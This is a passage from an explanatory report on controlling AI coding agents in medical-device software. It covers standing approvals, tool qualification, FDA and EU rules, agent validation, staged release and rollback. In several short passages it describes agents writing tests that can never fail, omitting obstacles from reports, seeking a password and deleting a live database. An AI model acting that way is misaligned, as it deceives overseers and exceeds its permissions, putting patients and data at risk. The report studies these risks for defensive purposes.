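Medical devices must also comply with the EU's device regulation, which uses different criteria for changes, so a change that the AI Act exempts may still have to go to the notified body. Regulators may eventually converge, since the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for countries that want to adopt predetermined change control plans, as RAPS reports in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

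### A standing approval for an agent

FDA's guidance and the AI Act's exception both concern AI inside a product. A company could apply the same idea to a coding agent by approving a class of changes once and letting the pipeline release each change that meets the terms. This standing approval would suit tasks in the lower risk tiers.

Suppose the pump company has a log viewer, a program that hospital pharmacists use to read the pumps' records. It can't send anything to a pump. It relies on 14 libraries, which are packages of code written by outsiders, and their authors frequently publish bug fixes. Many libraries have three-part version numbers, in which a change from 4.2.1 to 4.2.2 means that the author only fixed bugs. The company could approve these updates as follows:

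1. Permitted actions: the agent may move any of the 14 listed libraries to a newer bug-fix release. It may not add or remove a library, including those that other libraries bring in.
2. Permitted files: the agent may edit only the two files that list the libraries and their exact versions.
3. Source: each release must come from the company's internal store and be at least 14 days old.
4. Required tests: the pipeline runs all the approved tests and opens 500 stored pump logs. The agent cannot edit either.
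5. Thresholds: every test passes, the viewer shows the same values as the baseline version for all 500 logs, and it takes at most 10% longer to open them.
6. Limit on total change: the agent may make at most 20 updates. The pipeline always compares the result with the version a person last approved, so small slowdowns can't add up unnoticed.
7. Failure: the pipeline blocks the update, records the result and sends the change to the ordinary gate.
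8. Expiry: the approval ends after 90 days. It ends sooner if the company changes the tests or the agent's model, or has to roll back an update.
9. Owner: a named engineer signs the approval and answers for the updates made under it.

Most updates would pass without anyone looking at them. But suppose a new release of a library renames a function and the viewer stops working. The agent could fix this by editing one line of the viewer's code, but that line isn't in either of the permitted files. The change therefore goes to a person, even if it is perfect, just as the maker of the patient monitor has to go back to FDA with its improved model.

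Tests sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the change, for example because the test server has run out of disk space. As in FDA's guidance, the company can allow a second attempt once it knows the cause. A person, not the agent, should confirm the cause.

Even under these terms, a harmful update could get through. The agent may edit only two lines, but those can bring in thousands of lines of new code from outside the company. The version number reflects what the library's author intended, and the author may be mistaken or malicious. A release that secretly copies patient records could pass every test. The 14-day wait gives other users time to discover such a release, and restricting the viewer's network connections would limit the damage. The company shouldn't use the same approval for a library that the dose-limit check depends on.

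### Where the comparison with FDA's plans breaks down

Fibresolve gives one kind of answer, so testing it on a few hundred patients with known diagnoses can show fairly well whether an update has made it worse. An agent with access to the pump's code can alter anything the pump does, and no single score covers the display, the alarms, the motor and the dose limit. The manufacturer in FDA's scheme also chooses a few changes it expects to make, while an agent may complete its task in a way nobody expected.

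FDA's plans also have an outside reviewer and are backed by legal penalties. A standing approval has neither safeguard, and the team that writes it may be the one that wants faster releases, so someone outside the team should sign it. The threat of seizure gives a manufacturer a reason to stay within its plan, but an agent may exceed the approval's terms without recognising it. The pipeline therefore has to enforce those terms, and the agent must have no other route to production.

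The comparison is still somewhat useful because FDA is willing to consider plans in which a program updates the device automatically. FDA notes that these plans are more complex and suggests that manufacturers define boundaries for the updates. For an agent's changes, the pipeline needs to be able to check the finished change against those boundaries without relying on the agent's description.

| Agent's task | Boundary the pipeline can check | How well it holds |
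|---|---|---|
| Tidy the layout of the code | The compiled program is identical to the old one | Completely |
| Adjust how often a failed download is retried | The value is a whole number from 1 to 5 | Completely, if the company has tested all five |
| Correct spelling in help pages | No number, unit or word such as "not" changes | Well, though a wrong word can still mislead |
| Update libraries in the log viewer | Listed libraries, bug-fix releases, same results on stored logs | Partly, because outsiders write the code |
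| Improve the pump's display | Edits stay in the display folder | Poorly, because other functions may use the code |
| Fix bugs that hospitals report | None | Not at all |

The last two tasks describe a purpose, and almost any edit could serve it. An approval for "display improvements" could have let the rounding fault through. The company can sometimes replace such a task with a narrower one, such as changing only the colours and text sizes in a settings file, with the agent choosing from combinations nurses have already tried.

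Narrow approvals may not relieve reviewers much. If the pump company's backlog grows by 40 changes a day, standing approvals have to cover more than 40 a day to shrink it. Dependency management is among agents' most frequent tasks, so library updates could make up a useful share of those changes. A manager who still has a backlog will be tempted to add "and any small code changes needed" to the approval for the log viewer. That phrase would remove the approval's limits, so the company should treat any wider wording as a new approval, with its own tests and signature.

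## Must the agent itself be validated?

The standing approval for library updates ends if the pump company changes the agent's model. The pipeline checks every update whichever model produced it, but the checks can miss things, so the company also relies on the agent to some degree. What the company learned about the old model may not hold for the new one.

A manufacturer can trust a tool's work either because it checks every output or because it has validated the tool, in which case it can check fewer. The pump company needs to know little about the machine that fits the motors if it measures the flow of every finished pump, but if it measures only one pump in 50, it needs good evidence that the machine fits every motor correctly.

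### Tool qualification in aviation

Aviation has an explicit rule for when a tool must itself be qualified. Software for airliners generally follows DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011 together with DO-330, a companion document on tools. A developer must qualify a tool if nobody verifies its output and it eliminates, reduces or automates a step that DO-178C requires. This means showing that the tool gives at least as much confidence as the step it replaces. The rule applies to a particular use of a tool, so a program that generates code needs no qualification if engineers verify the generated code as they would verify their own.

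The work required depends on what the tool's mistakes could do. DO-330 has five levels, of which TQL-1 is the strictest. For the most critical flight software, they apply like this:

| What the tool does | What its mistake could do | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the flight software | Put a fault into the aircraft | TQL-1 |
| Automates a check, and the developer uses the result to justify skipping other steps | Miss a fault that the skipped steps would have caught | TQL-4 |
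| Automates a check and nothing more | Miss a fault | TQL-5 |

At TQL-5, the developer mainly has to define what the tool must do and test that it does so. At TQL-1, the tool needs about the same rigour as the flight software, including a documented design and source code that engineers can trace to requirements.

If the pump company followed this rule, an agent could write the display code without being qualified, as long as the company fully verified the code. An agent that ran the dose-limit tests and judged the results would need TQL-5. If a manager then cancelled the code review because the agent's tests had passed, the agent would need TQL-4. If the agent's code went into pumps unverified, the agent would need TQL-1, which no language model could realistically meet. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, which engineers can't trace to requirements. The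 company therefore has to verify any agent-written code that could kill someone.

### AI tools under US device rules

US device makers must validate the software they use in production or in their quality system for its intended use. FDA's February guidance on such software explicitly includes AI tools. An agent that maintains quality records must therefore be validated, while one that drafts ordinary business email need not be. Because FDA rates each function by its process risk, the same agent may need thorough testing for one job and very little for another. Manufacturers can also test a tool less if they verify all of the process's output, which is close to aviation's rule.

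FDA gives the example of a tool that records how a tester uses a production system's screens and turns the recording into test scripts. The manufacturer reruns the scripts whenever it modifies those screens. If the tool fails, updates may be late, but nobody should be hurt because the tool runs in a separate test environment. The manufacturer therefore rates the tool a low process risk.

This reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that can leave the test environment. Unlike a tool that records mouse clicks, such an agent might look for a hospital's password when its data runs out. The reasoning also fails if the company relies on the agent's tests to release a product. Suppose the agent writes a dose-limit test that can never fail, and the company ships the pump because the test passed. The agent's mistake has then reached the ward even though the agent never left the test environment. The low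 rating is justified only if another check would catch what the agent's tests miss.

Another of FDA's examples is a debugger, which a developer uses to step through code while writing a program for the quality system. The developer removes all debugging content before the program goes into use, and FDA does not apply its quality system requirements to the debugger. An agent that only explains an error message is comparable to the debugger, but an agent that writes the correction is not, because its code stays in the program.

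For low-risk functions, FDA accepts that evaluating the supplier may give a manufacturer all the assurance it needs, and suggests audits, certifications and a review of the supplier's development practices. The supplier's own assurances are not enough. McGhee (2026), in *Innovation and Regulation*, summarises a talk by Ib Alstrup, an inspector at the Danish Medicines Agency, who described a drug company that had accepted its cloud supplier's assurances about a critical system. Inspectors found that nobody had validated the system. The supplier refused to deal with the auditors, and the product's approval was delayed by four months. Even passing every audit doesn't show that a supplier's model will notice a dose limit in the pump company's code.

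Drapeau (2026) reports in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that FDA sent a drug manufacturer a warning letter in April with a separate subsection on inappropriate use of AI. The manufacturer had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit.

### Europe's proposed ban

European regulators have proposed that drug makers should not use generative AI for critical work. Their draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, went out for consultation in July 2025 as a supplement to Annex 11. In critical applications of good manufacturing practice (GMP), meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, it would allow only AI models that are static (they don't learn during use) and deterministic (the same input always gives the same output). Large language models, on which coding agents run, "should not be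 used in critical GMP applications". In non-critical applications, a qualified person would have to make sure that their outputs are suitable.

The ban would clearly cover an agent that decides whether a batch of medicine passes inspection. It may not cover an agent that writes a program for the factory, because the finished program can be deterministic and the company can validate it in the usual way. Drapeau points out that the draft doesn't use the word "agent".

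The draft lets the company test a model less if the model only advises a person. The company must then monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any manual process, and may have to check every output.

Checking outputs one at a time can miss errors that only show up as a pattern. A consultant writing in Pharmaceutical Online describes a drug company that used an AI tool to rate the risk of deviations, which are departures from normal procedure. The quality team approved every rating, and each looked reasonable. Reviewers noticed that one site never received a high rating only when they compared several months of ratings by site. The company had trained the model on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging. The model's ratings depended on words such as "sterile", and deviations described without them were rated low or medium. The company now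 requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

Alstrup, who is also rapporteur of the group drafting the annex, explained the case for a ban in the talk that McGhee summarises. The talk does not state an official position. Language models make false statements in confident language and tend to give an answer even when they lack the information to answer correctly. Human review may not make up for this, because people become less vigilant when the output is usually right. The group was considering whether to keep the ban, allow these models with human review, or allow them with technical guardrails that block or flag bad outputs.

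Drug makers want the ban lifted. ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, argues that it would restrict innovation and that companies should be allowed to use generative models if they evaluate them rigorously and justify their use based on risk. Drapeau adds that the industry already controls processes that vary, including biological tests and human work. He proposes qualifying a specific person using a specific version of a system for a specific task. He bases this on the trial run of a sterile filling line, in which staff fill containers with a growth medium instead of the drug, and the people and equipment pass or fail together.

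The critics are right that determinism is a poor measure of safety. The pump's faulty rounding function is deterministic and accepts 5.04 every time. But determinism makes test results easier to rely on later, because an unchanged system will give the same answer to the same input. The aviation standard DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, reflected a similar view by allowing developers to qualify only deterministic tools. A company that uses a nondeterministic agent needs other evidence that the agent will keep behaving as it did in testing.

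The European Medicines Agency (EMA) reopened the question after the consultation showed support for allowing generative AI. It held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with an open day for experts and a closed day for the drafting group. The workshop's page, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, lists several questions, including whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight is enough. The open day probably favoured allowing generative AI, since EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from industry associations for all six topics.

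In an interview with O'Connell (2026) for *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' working group, described a possible compromise. The final annex could give less weight to whether a model is deterministic and more to its impact on patients and products and how well the company can reduce the risk. The annex was still a draft in November. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, give early 2027 as the expected publication date.

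### Why an agent is hard to validate

An agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in the next. A language model usually picks each word at random from a range of likely ones, and in a long task an early difference can lead the agent to edit a different file. An agent that completes a task correctly in 90% of runs has only about a 35% chance of getting it right ten times in a row (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). One successful test therefore shows that the agent is able to do the task, but doesn't show how reliably it will do it.

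The agent can also change without the company doing anything. Drapeau notes that a supplier hosting the model can change the model, its built-in instructions or its safety filters on the supplier's own schedule. An update can make an agent better overall but worse at something the company depends on. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra left obstacles out of its reports more often than its predecessor did in two of OpenAI's tests. Added instructions reduced these omissions, so the behaviour depends on the instructions as well as the model.

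Some of the changes come from inside the company. An engineer may add a sentence to the agent's prompt or connect the agent to a new tool. Many agents also keep notes, called memory, between sessions. If the pump company's agent once noted that the limit tests are slow and rarely needed, it may skip them months later, even though the model, prompt and tools have not changed since the company tested it.

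The company also can't be sure that its tests are new to the model. The draft annex requires manufacturers to keep test data out of training, but Drapeau points out that the user of an outside model can't inspect the supplier's training data. A model that has seen a problem and its solution may repeat the solution without being able to solve a new one.

### Controlling the agent's configuration

A company can't validate an agent for everything it might do, but it can treat the agent as a configuration, test that configuration on the kind of work it will be used for, and retest it when any part changes. The draft annex would apply similar change and configuration control to the models it allows.

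| Part of the agent | How it can change | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier updates or withdraws it | Request a fixed version and log which version answered |
| Supplier's instructions and filters | The supplier edits them, perhaps under the same version name | Require notice by contract and repeat a few test tasks every day |
| Company's prompts | An employee edits a file | Store them with the code and review every edit |
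| Tools and permissions | A tool gets a new release or someone adds a connection | Fix the versions and approve each new connection |
| Memory | The agent adds notes as it works | Start each task from an approved copy |

Pinning the model to a fixed version removes one source of change, though its output will still vary between runs. The company can use that version only as long as the supplier offers it, so it should know when the version will be withdrawn and leave time to test the replacement.

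The tests should be a fixed suite of tasks resembling the agent's real work. The pump company could use 100 past changes whose correct outcomes it knows, including the display change that affected the dose limit. Some tasks should tempt the agent to go wrong. One could omit the file that simulates the motor, to see whether the agent reports that it is missing. Another could leave a fake password in a settings file. The pipeline should score what the agent did, not what it reported. It should also count dangerous failures separately, because an attempt to use the password matters more than several untidy edits.

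The company repeats the suite after every update and compares the results. This takes more runs than a manager might expect. Suppose the old version succeeds in 90% of runs and the new one in 84%. For an 80% chance of detecting this drop with an ordinary test at the 5% significance level, the number of runs needed for each version is roughly:

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.84 × 0.16) / 0.06² ≈ 490

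The factor 7.84 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection, the brackets contain the variability of the two versions, and 0.06 is the drop. With 100 tasks, that means running each about five times. The formula treats the runs as independent, but an agent that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again, so adding tasks helps more than adding repeats.

The company should keep the suite private and replace some tasks regularly. The company's own past changes are less likely than public code to be in the training data. But running the suite on a hosted model sends the tasks to the supplier, so the contract should bar the supplier from training on them.

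That contract should also require notice before the supplier changes the model, its built-in instructions or its filters. Small customers may be unable to negotiate this. One question at EMA's workshop was how manufacturers can keep track of such changes when they buy AI as a cloud service. The daily test tasks partly substitute for notice, since they may reveal an unannounced change if its effect is large. When a supplier must fix a security problem at once, the company should accept the new version but suspend its standing approvals until the agent has passed the suite again.

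A good result shows that this configuration handled these tasks acceptably. That can justify choosing one agent over another, or continuing a standing approval for help pages after an update, but not dropping the review of dose-limit changes, because no realistic number of clean runs gives enough assurance against a fault that could kill a patient.

### An agent that assesses changes

Agents can also do the paperwork of change control. *Agentic AI for Change Management*, which St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues submitted to a journal in February 2026, describes an agent that assesses changes to medical devices that contain AI. The assessment has 35 sections, covering topics including the software's safety class, the requirements of IEC 62304, risk management, cybersecurity, the EU's AI Act and monitoring after sale. Specialised agents handle different sections, and people still make the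 clinical and regulatory decisions. The case study is a start-up called MemoryTell.

St John Lynch and colleagues project that the agent will cut both assessment time and reviewers' hours by 68%. They also project that completeness of the documentation will rise from 62% to 98%, with every risk linked to the measures that control it and the tests that verify them. They call these benefits "theoretical", so the figures are not measured results. According to *AI-Agentic-Change Management Process v.4.0* (St John Lynch, 2026), MemoryTell received version 4.0 of the tool only on 20 May, three months after the paper was submitted. The study concerns a single company, and its lead author holds the copyright in the tool.

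The figures also don't measure whether an assessment is right. For the pump's display change, an agent could fill in all 35 sections, link every known risk to a test, and still wrongly conclude that the rounding function affects only the screen. The documentation would be complete, but the dose limit would fail. A polished document might also make reviewers less likely to look for the mistake.

The saving in reviewers' hours is good if they used to spend most of their time copying version numbers and looking up clauses, because the agent frees them to think about the risks. But if an assessment that took ten hours now takes 3.2, reviewers have about five and a half minutes for each section. If they keep to that time by accepting the agent's conclusions, the agent has replaced a required step and nobody is verifying its output. In aviation, an agent used this way would have to be qualified.

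According to *Change Description*, the tool's web form, a full assessment takes 15 to 20 minutes to generate and is a draft for human review. A manufacturer could therefore test the tool quickly before relying on it, by entering 30 past changes whose effects it now knows, including several that weakened a protection, and counting how many of the weakened protections the agent misses. A team that hasn't seen the agent's drafts should assess the same changes, so that the manufacturer can compare the agent with the people whose time it would save.

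## How do staged release and rollback limit the harm of a bad change?

Some faulty changes will pass every gate. The harm they cause depends on how many people use the faulty version before someone stops it, and on whether anyone can undo its effects. In a staged release, the company gives a change to a small share of users first, then to more users only if monitoring shows no fault. If a fault appears, the company rolls the change back. This can confine a failure to four hospitals instead of 400. However, some faults don't show up in the first group, and some effects remain after a rollback.

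### Widening a release step by step

CISA (2024), the US government's cybersecurity agency, recommends staged release in a guide it wrote with the FBI and the Australian Cyber Security Centre. Suppose the pump company stages a new version of its log viewer, which pharmacists in 400 hospitals use:

1. First group: the company's own staff try the new version, then four hospitals get it. They should differ in size, equipment and network, because four similar hospitals reveal little about the other 396.
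2. Measures: the pipeline counts crashes and logs that fail to open, and compares the figures with those from hospitals still on the old version. The company sets the acceptable limits in advance.
3. Waiting time: the version stays with the first group for a set number of days and a set number of opened logs. A quiet holiday week shouldn't count as a test.
4. Widening: the version goes to 40 hospitals, then 150, then all of them, with the same checks each time.
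5. Automatic stop: if a measure passes its limit, the pipeline halts the release and restores the old version without waiting for a person.

Amazon also releases changes in waves. According to AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies*, each wave starts on a single server, and a typical update then replaces at most a third of the servers at a time so that the rest can carry the load. Graphite, a company that sells code review tools, says Amazon usually waits at least one hour after the single server, at least 12 hours after the first region, and at least two to four hours after each later one. A team can also require a minimum number of uses, such as 100 requests of a particular kind, before the release continues.

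Automatic stops can be frequent. paddo reports that Stripe, a payments company, released its payment software 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those releases. Stripe didn't say how many were false alarms. If rollback is easy, a false alarm only delays a release, so the pump company can set strict limits. It should keep those limits where the agent can't edit them, as it does with the approved tests.

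### Holding changes in staging

A company can also make a change wait before any user gets it. *LLM-Augmented Release Intelligence* (Bhati, 2026) describes a software release platform where code moves through development, staging and production branches. Code must spend at least six days in staging before entering production. New code can't enter staging while staging still differs from production, so one batch has to leave staging before the next arrives.

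The script that enforces these rules also blocks promotions that would remove an urgent fix. Suppose the pump company's engineers correct an overdose fault directly in the production branch. The development branch still contains the fault, and an agent working there may have no record of the emergency. A later routine promotion would overwrite the correction and bring the fault back. The script prevents this by checking for fixes that exist only in the branch about to receive the new code.

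An operator can override this block, so the company should not give agents that power. Bhati describes the rules but doesn't measure whether they prevent failures. The rules also make releases larger. If the company merges 40 changes a day, 240 accumulate in six days, and DORA's research suggests that such large releases are riskier and harder to diagnose. Only testers use the software in staging, so six days there may expose it to very few of the situations that arise in hospitals.

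### How many uses reveal a fault?

The chance that the first group reveals a fault is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here p is the chance that a single use triggers the fault and that a person or monitoring program notices it, and n is the number of uses in the first group. The chance that the fault goes unnoticed through all n uses is (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for a run of clean deployments.

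Suppose a fault in the log viewer strikes once in 10,000 uses, monitoring always notices it, and each hospital opens 50 logs a day:

| Uses | Chance of detection | Time with 4 hospitals | Time with 40 hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 5 days | Half a day |
| 10,000 | 63% | 50 days | 5 days |
| 30,000 | 95% | 150 days | 15 days |

Running the change at four hospitals for a week would probably not reveal this fault. Waiting for a minimum of 100 requests, as in Amazon's example, would reveal it only 1% of the time. Short waits are still useful because they catch changes that break something outright.

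The formula assumes that uses are independent and equally likely to trigger the fault, and that one occurrence is enough to recognise it. If the old version already crashes once in 10,000 uses, a single crash in the new version doesn't show that the change introduced a fault, and the company needs enough uses to tell whether crashes have become more common.

Silent faults take longer to find. When the rounding fault lets a pump exceed a drug's limit, the pump runs normally and the screen shows a permitted rate. If this happens in one infusion in 10,000 and staff notice one case in ten, p, the chance of detecting the fault in any one infusion, falls to one in 100,000. The company then needs about 300,000 infusions for a 95% chance of detection, and by the time staff notice a case, ten infusions on average will have exceeded the limit. A program that compares every pump's log with the unrounded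 drug limits would catch the first case as soon as it read the log. Better monitoring can therefore save more time than a larger first group.

If the first group never encounters the conditions that trigger the fault, p is zero for that group, and the chance of detection is zero for any n. Faults that need heavy load are especially likely to go undetected, because a small group produces little load.

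### CrowdStrike's update in July 2024

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed more than 8.5 million Windows computers, according to The Stack. The update contained configuration data that defined what suspicious behaviour CrowdStrike's program on each computer should look for. CrowdStrike didn't stage this kind of data, although its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows that it already staged new versions of the program itself. Those went first to its own staff, then to early adopters, and then to other customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

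CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a definition file that listed 21 input fields when the program supplied only 20 values. Four earlier updates had worked because they accepted anything in the 21st field, as did the 12 automated test cases, so the program never tried to read a value there. The July update required a specific value in that field. The program tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had released the update partly because the earlier ones had succeeded, although they had not tested the 21st field.

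Staging would almost certainly have caught this fault. An affected computer crashed at the next routine message between Windows programs, so p was close to 1, and a first group of 100 computers would probably have revealed the problem within minutes. CrowdStrike now releases such data to successively larger groups, waits between groups, and gives customers more control over when they receive it.

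CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that hadn't yet received it. The withdrawal didn't repair those that had already crashed, and staff had to fix many of them by hand. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the release.

This data went out quickly because it helps customers detect new kinds of attack, and a slow release leaves most of them without it for longer. CISA likewise advises companies to consider a different pace for urgent security fixes. But releasing the data to only 100 computers for the first hour would have delayed the protection very little and prevented nearly all of the damage.

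Companies that use agents should watch for the same gap between code and configuration. Amazon closes it by sending configuration changes through pipelines with the same safety checks and automatic rollback as code, Clare Liguori explains in an article reprinted by AWS (2021). An agent's prompt needs similar treatment. In April 2026, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude Code to three changes that had passed internal tests. One was an instruction to be less wordy, which made the agent's code worse. paddo quotes Anthropic's promise to use waiting periods and gradual rollouts for such changes, but warns that a six-hour stage can't reveal a problem that users report only after three weeks.

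### Microsoft's outage in November 2026

Exchange Online (Microsoft's email service) and many related services failed on 12 November 2026. The disruption lasted almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft traced the outage to a July update for the servers that handle connections to these services. The update had passed its load tests and run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. But the tests focused on machines with fewer processor cores, and the defect was worse on machines with more.

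Microsoft (2026) says three conditions together triggered the defect: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal and says it would have caused no disruption without the defect. When a server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next one, which then failed too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) adds that the barriers meant to keep a failure within one region didn't work.

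A lightly loaded first group couldn't have revealed this defect, however gradually Microsoft released the July update. Three months of worldwide use is far longer than any ordinary waiting period. A load test on the newest machines might have found the defect, so staged release can't replace tests under the most demanding conditions the company expects.

The age of the change also made recovery harder. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, said the usual rollback tools couldn't quickly revert a change that was several months old. Engineers instead wrote an update that returned the affected code to its earlier behaviour. Restarted servers kept failing under the waiting traffic, so Microsoft brought them back in batches. During an outage of its Azure cloud service in October 2025, Microsoft did have a usable earlier version and deployed that "last known good" configuration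 in phases. Even then, more than six hours passed before it declared the outage over, according to the times in CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*.

Microsoft said the November outage was "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents" (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft 365 Outage*). The outage is therefore evidence about the limits of staging and rollback, and it shouldn't count as a failure of AI-written code.

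### Why patients can't be the first group

Staged release finds faults by letting them happen to users. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 uses, it takes 30,000 uses to have a 95% chance of finding it, and the fault will occur three times on average in that many uses. In a log viewer, that means three crashes, but in a drug pump, three patients might get too much of a drug. If the company notices the first case and stops every pump at once, that number might be limited to one.

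The law also limits staged release. In the United States, a company that wants to study an unproven device on patients generally needs an ethics committee's approval and the patients' informed consent, and for riskier devices it also needs FDA's permission. It can't avoid these rules by calling the study a staged release. A device maker therefore has to finish verification and validation before the first ward gets the new software. It can still send the validated version to three hospitals before the rest, as an extra precaution. A fair way to tell such a precaution from a study is to ask whether the company would be willing to release the same version to every hospital that day.

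After release, device makers collect and analyse experience with devices in use, which is called post-market surveillance. Much of it begins with complaints, like the pharmacist's report of an infusion at 0.14 when the maximum was 0.1. The company must investigate whether the pump failed and decide whether to tell FDA. It generally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that the device may have caused, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. If it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm, it has five working days to report. Complaints depend on somebody noticing the problem, so EU law also requires manufacturers to gather data actively.

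The company then takes corrective action against the cause, which here includes the practice of analysing only the display, and later checks that the action worked. It may also have to recall the pumps. FDA counts corrections made where the device is, such as installing new software on the ward, as recalls, so the pumps may not have to be sent back. FDA puts a recall in class I, the most serious class, if the device could well cause serious harm or death.

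A recall is much slower than a rollback on a server. The company has to identify every pump with the faulty version, warn the hospitals and tell them how to work safely in the meantime. Some pumps may be in storage, and staff can't update a pump during an infusion.

### What rollback can't restore

Rollback replaces the faulty program but doesn't undo many of its effects. Microsoft eventually restored its email service, but some messages never reached their recipients, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026). CISA advises planning recovery with extra care where automatic rollback isn't possible.

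| Action | What the company can restore afterwards | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Install a new version | The old program | The old version, and data that both versions can read |
| Delete records | Whatever a copy still contains | Backups and delayed deletion |
| Send a message | Nothing, though it can send a correction | A delay or an approval before sending |
| Make a payment | The money, if the recipient returns it | A spending limit and a tested way to reclaim the money |
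| Deliver a dose | Nothing, though staff can treat the patient | A working limit check in the pump |

Backups restore data only up to the moment of the last copy. If the pump company copies its database at 2 a.m. and an agent deletes the original at 5 p.m., 15 hours of records are lost unless the database also keeps a log of every change. Slow damage is worse because it can reach every backup. If an agent's script corrupts a few records a day for three months before anyone notices, and the company keeps backups for only 60 days, every remaining copy contains errors.

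With delayed deletion, a command to delete a record only hides it, and the system erases it after, say, 30 days. Until then, anyone with the right access can restore it. The agent's account should be able to hide records but not to erase them or shorten the delay. A person should handle data that must be erased sooner, for example when the law requires prompt erasure.

Changes to a database's structure can make rollback dangerous. Suppose an agent converts the maximum doses in a hospital's drug list from milligrams to micrograms, so that 0.5 becomes 500. The new program handles the new units correctly, but the company finds an unrelated fault and restores the old program. The old program reads 500 as milligrams and allows a thousand times the intended maximum.

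A two-step change avoids this. In the first step, the agent adds a new column for micrograms and leaves the old column alone, and the new program keeps both up to date. The company can then go back to the old program at any time. Weeks later, when no program reads the old column, a separate change removes it. Only this second step is hard to reverse, so the company can give it a stricter gate. Before release, Amazon also tests whether old and new versions can run side by side, and its sample checklist for reviewers includes a question about whether they can roll a change back without problems.

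### When an agent acts directly

When an agent submits code, the company has time to test it and release it slowly, but a command to delete records or send messages takes effect as soon as the agent runs it. This happened on Replit, where an agent deleted a live database. The company therefore has to set up backups, delays and limits before it gives an agent that kind of access. An end-of-day review of the agent's actions can help explain the damage but comes too late to prevent it.

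Limiting how fast an agent can act reduces the harm it can do before it is stopped. If an agent sends 20 messages a second to the wrong people and an alarm takes five minutes to stop it, it will send 6,000 messages. A cap of 50 messages an hour would limit that to 50. Payments need a further protection, because an agent that gets no confirmation may send the same payment again. If each payment has a unique number and the payment system ignores repeated numbers, a retry won't pay twice.

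The company can also build stages into the agent's actions. For instance, when the agent notifies 4,000 pharmacists about a recall, the system can send ten messages and hold the rest until a person has read those ten and confirmed that they went to the right hospitals. A single large payment can't be staged this way, so a person should approve it beforehand.

A delay or a saved copy can't help once a drug is in a patient's vein. The pump itself must therefore reject any infusion rate above the limit, whether a nurse, an agent or another program requested it.
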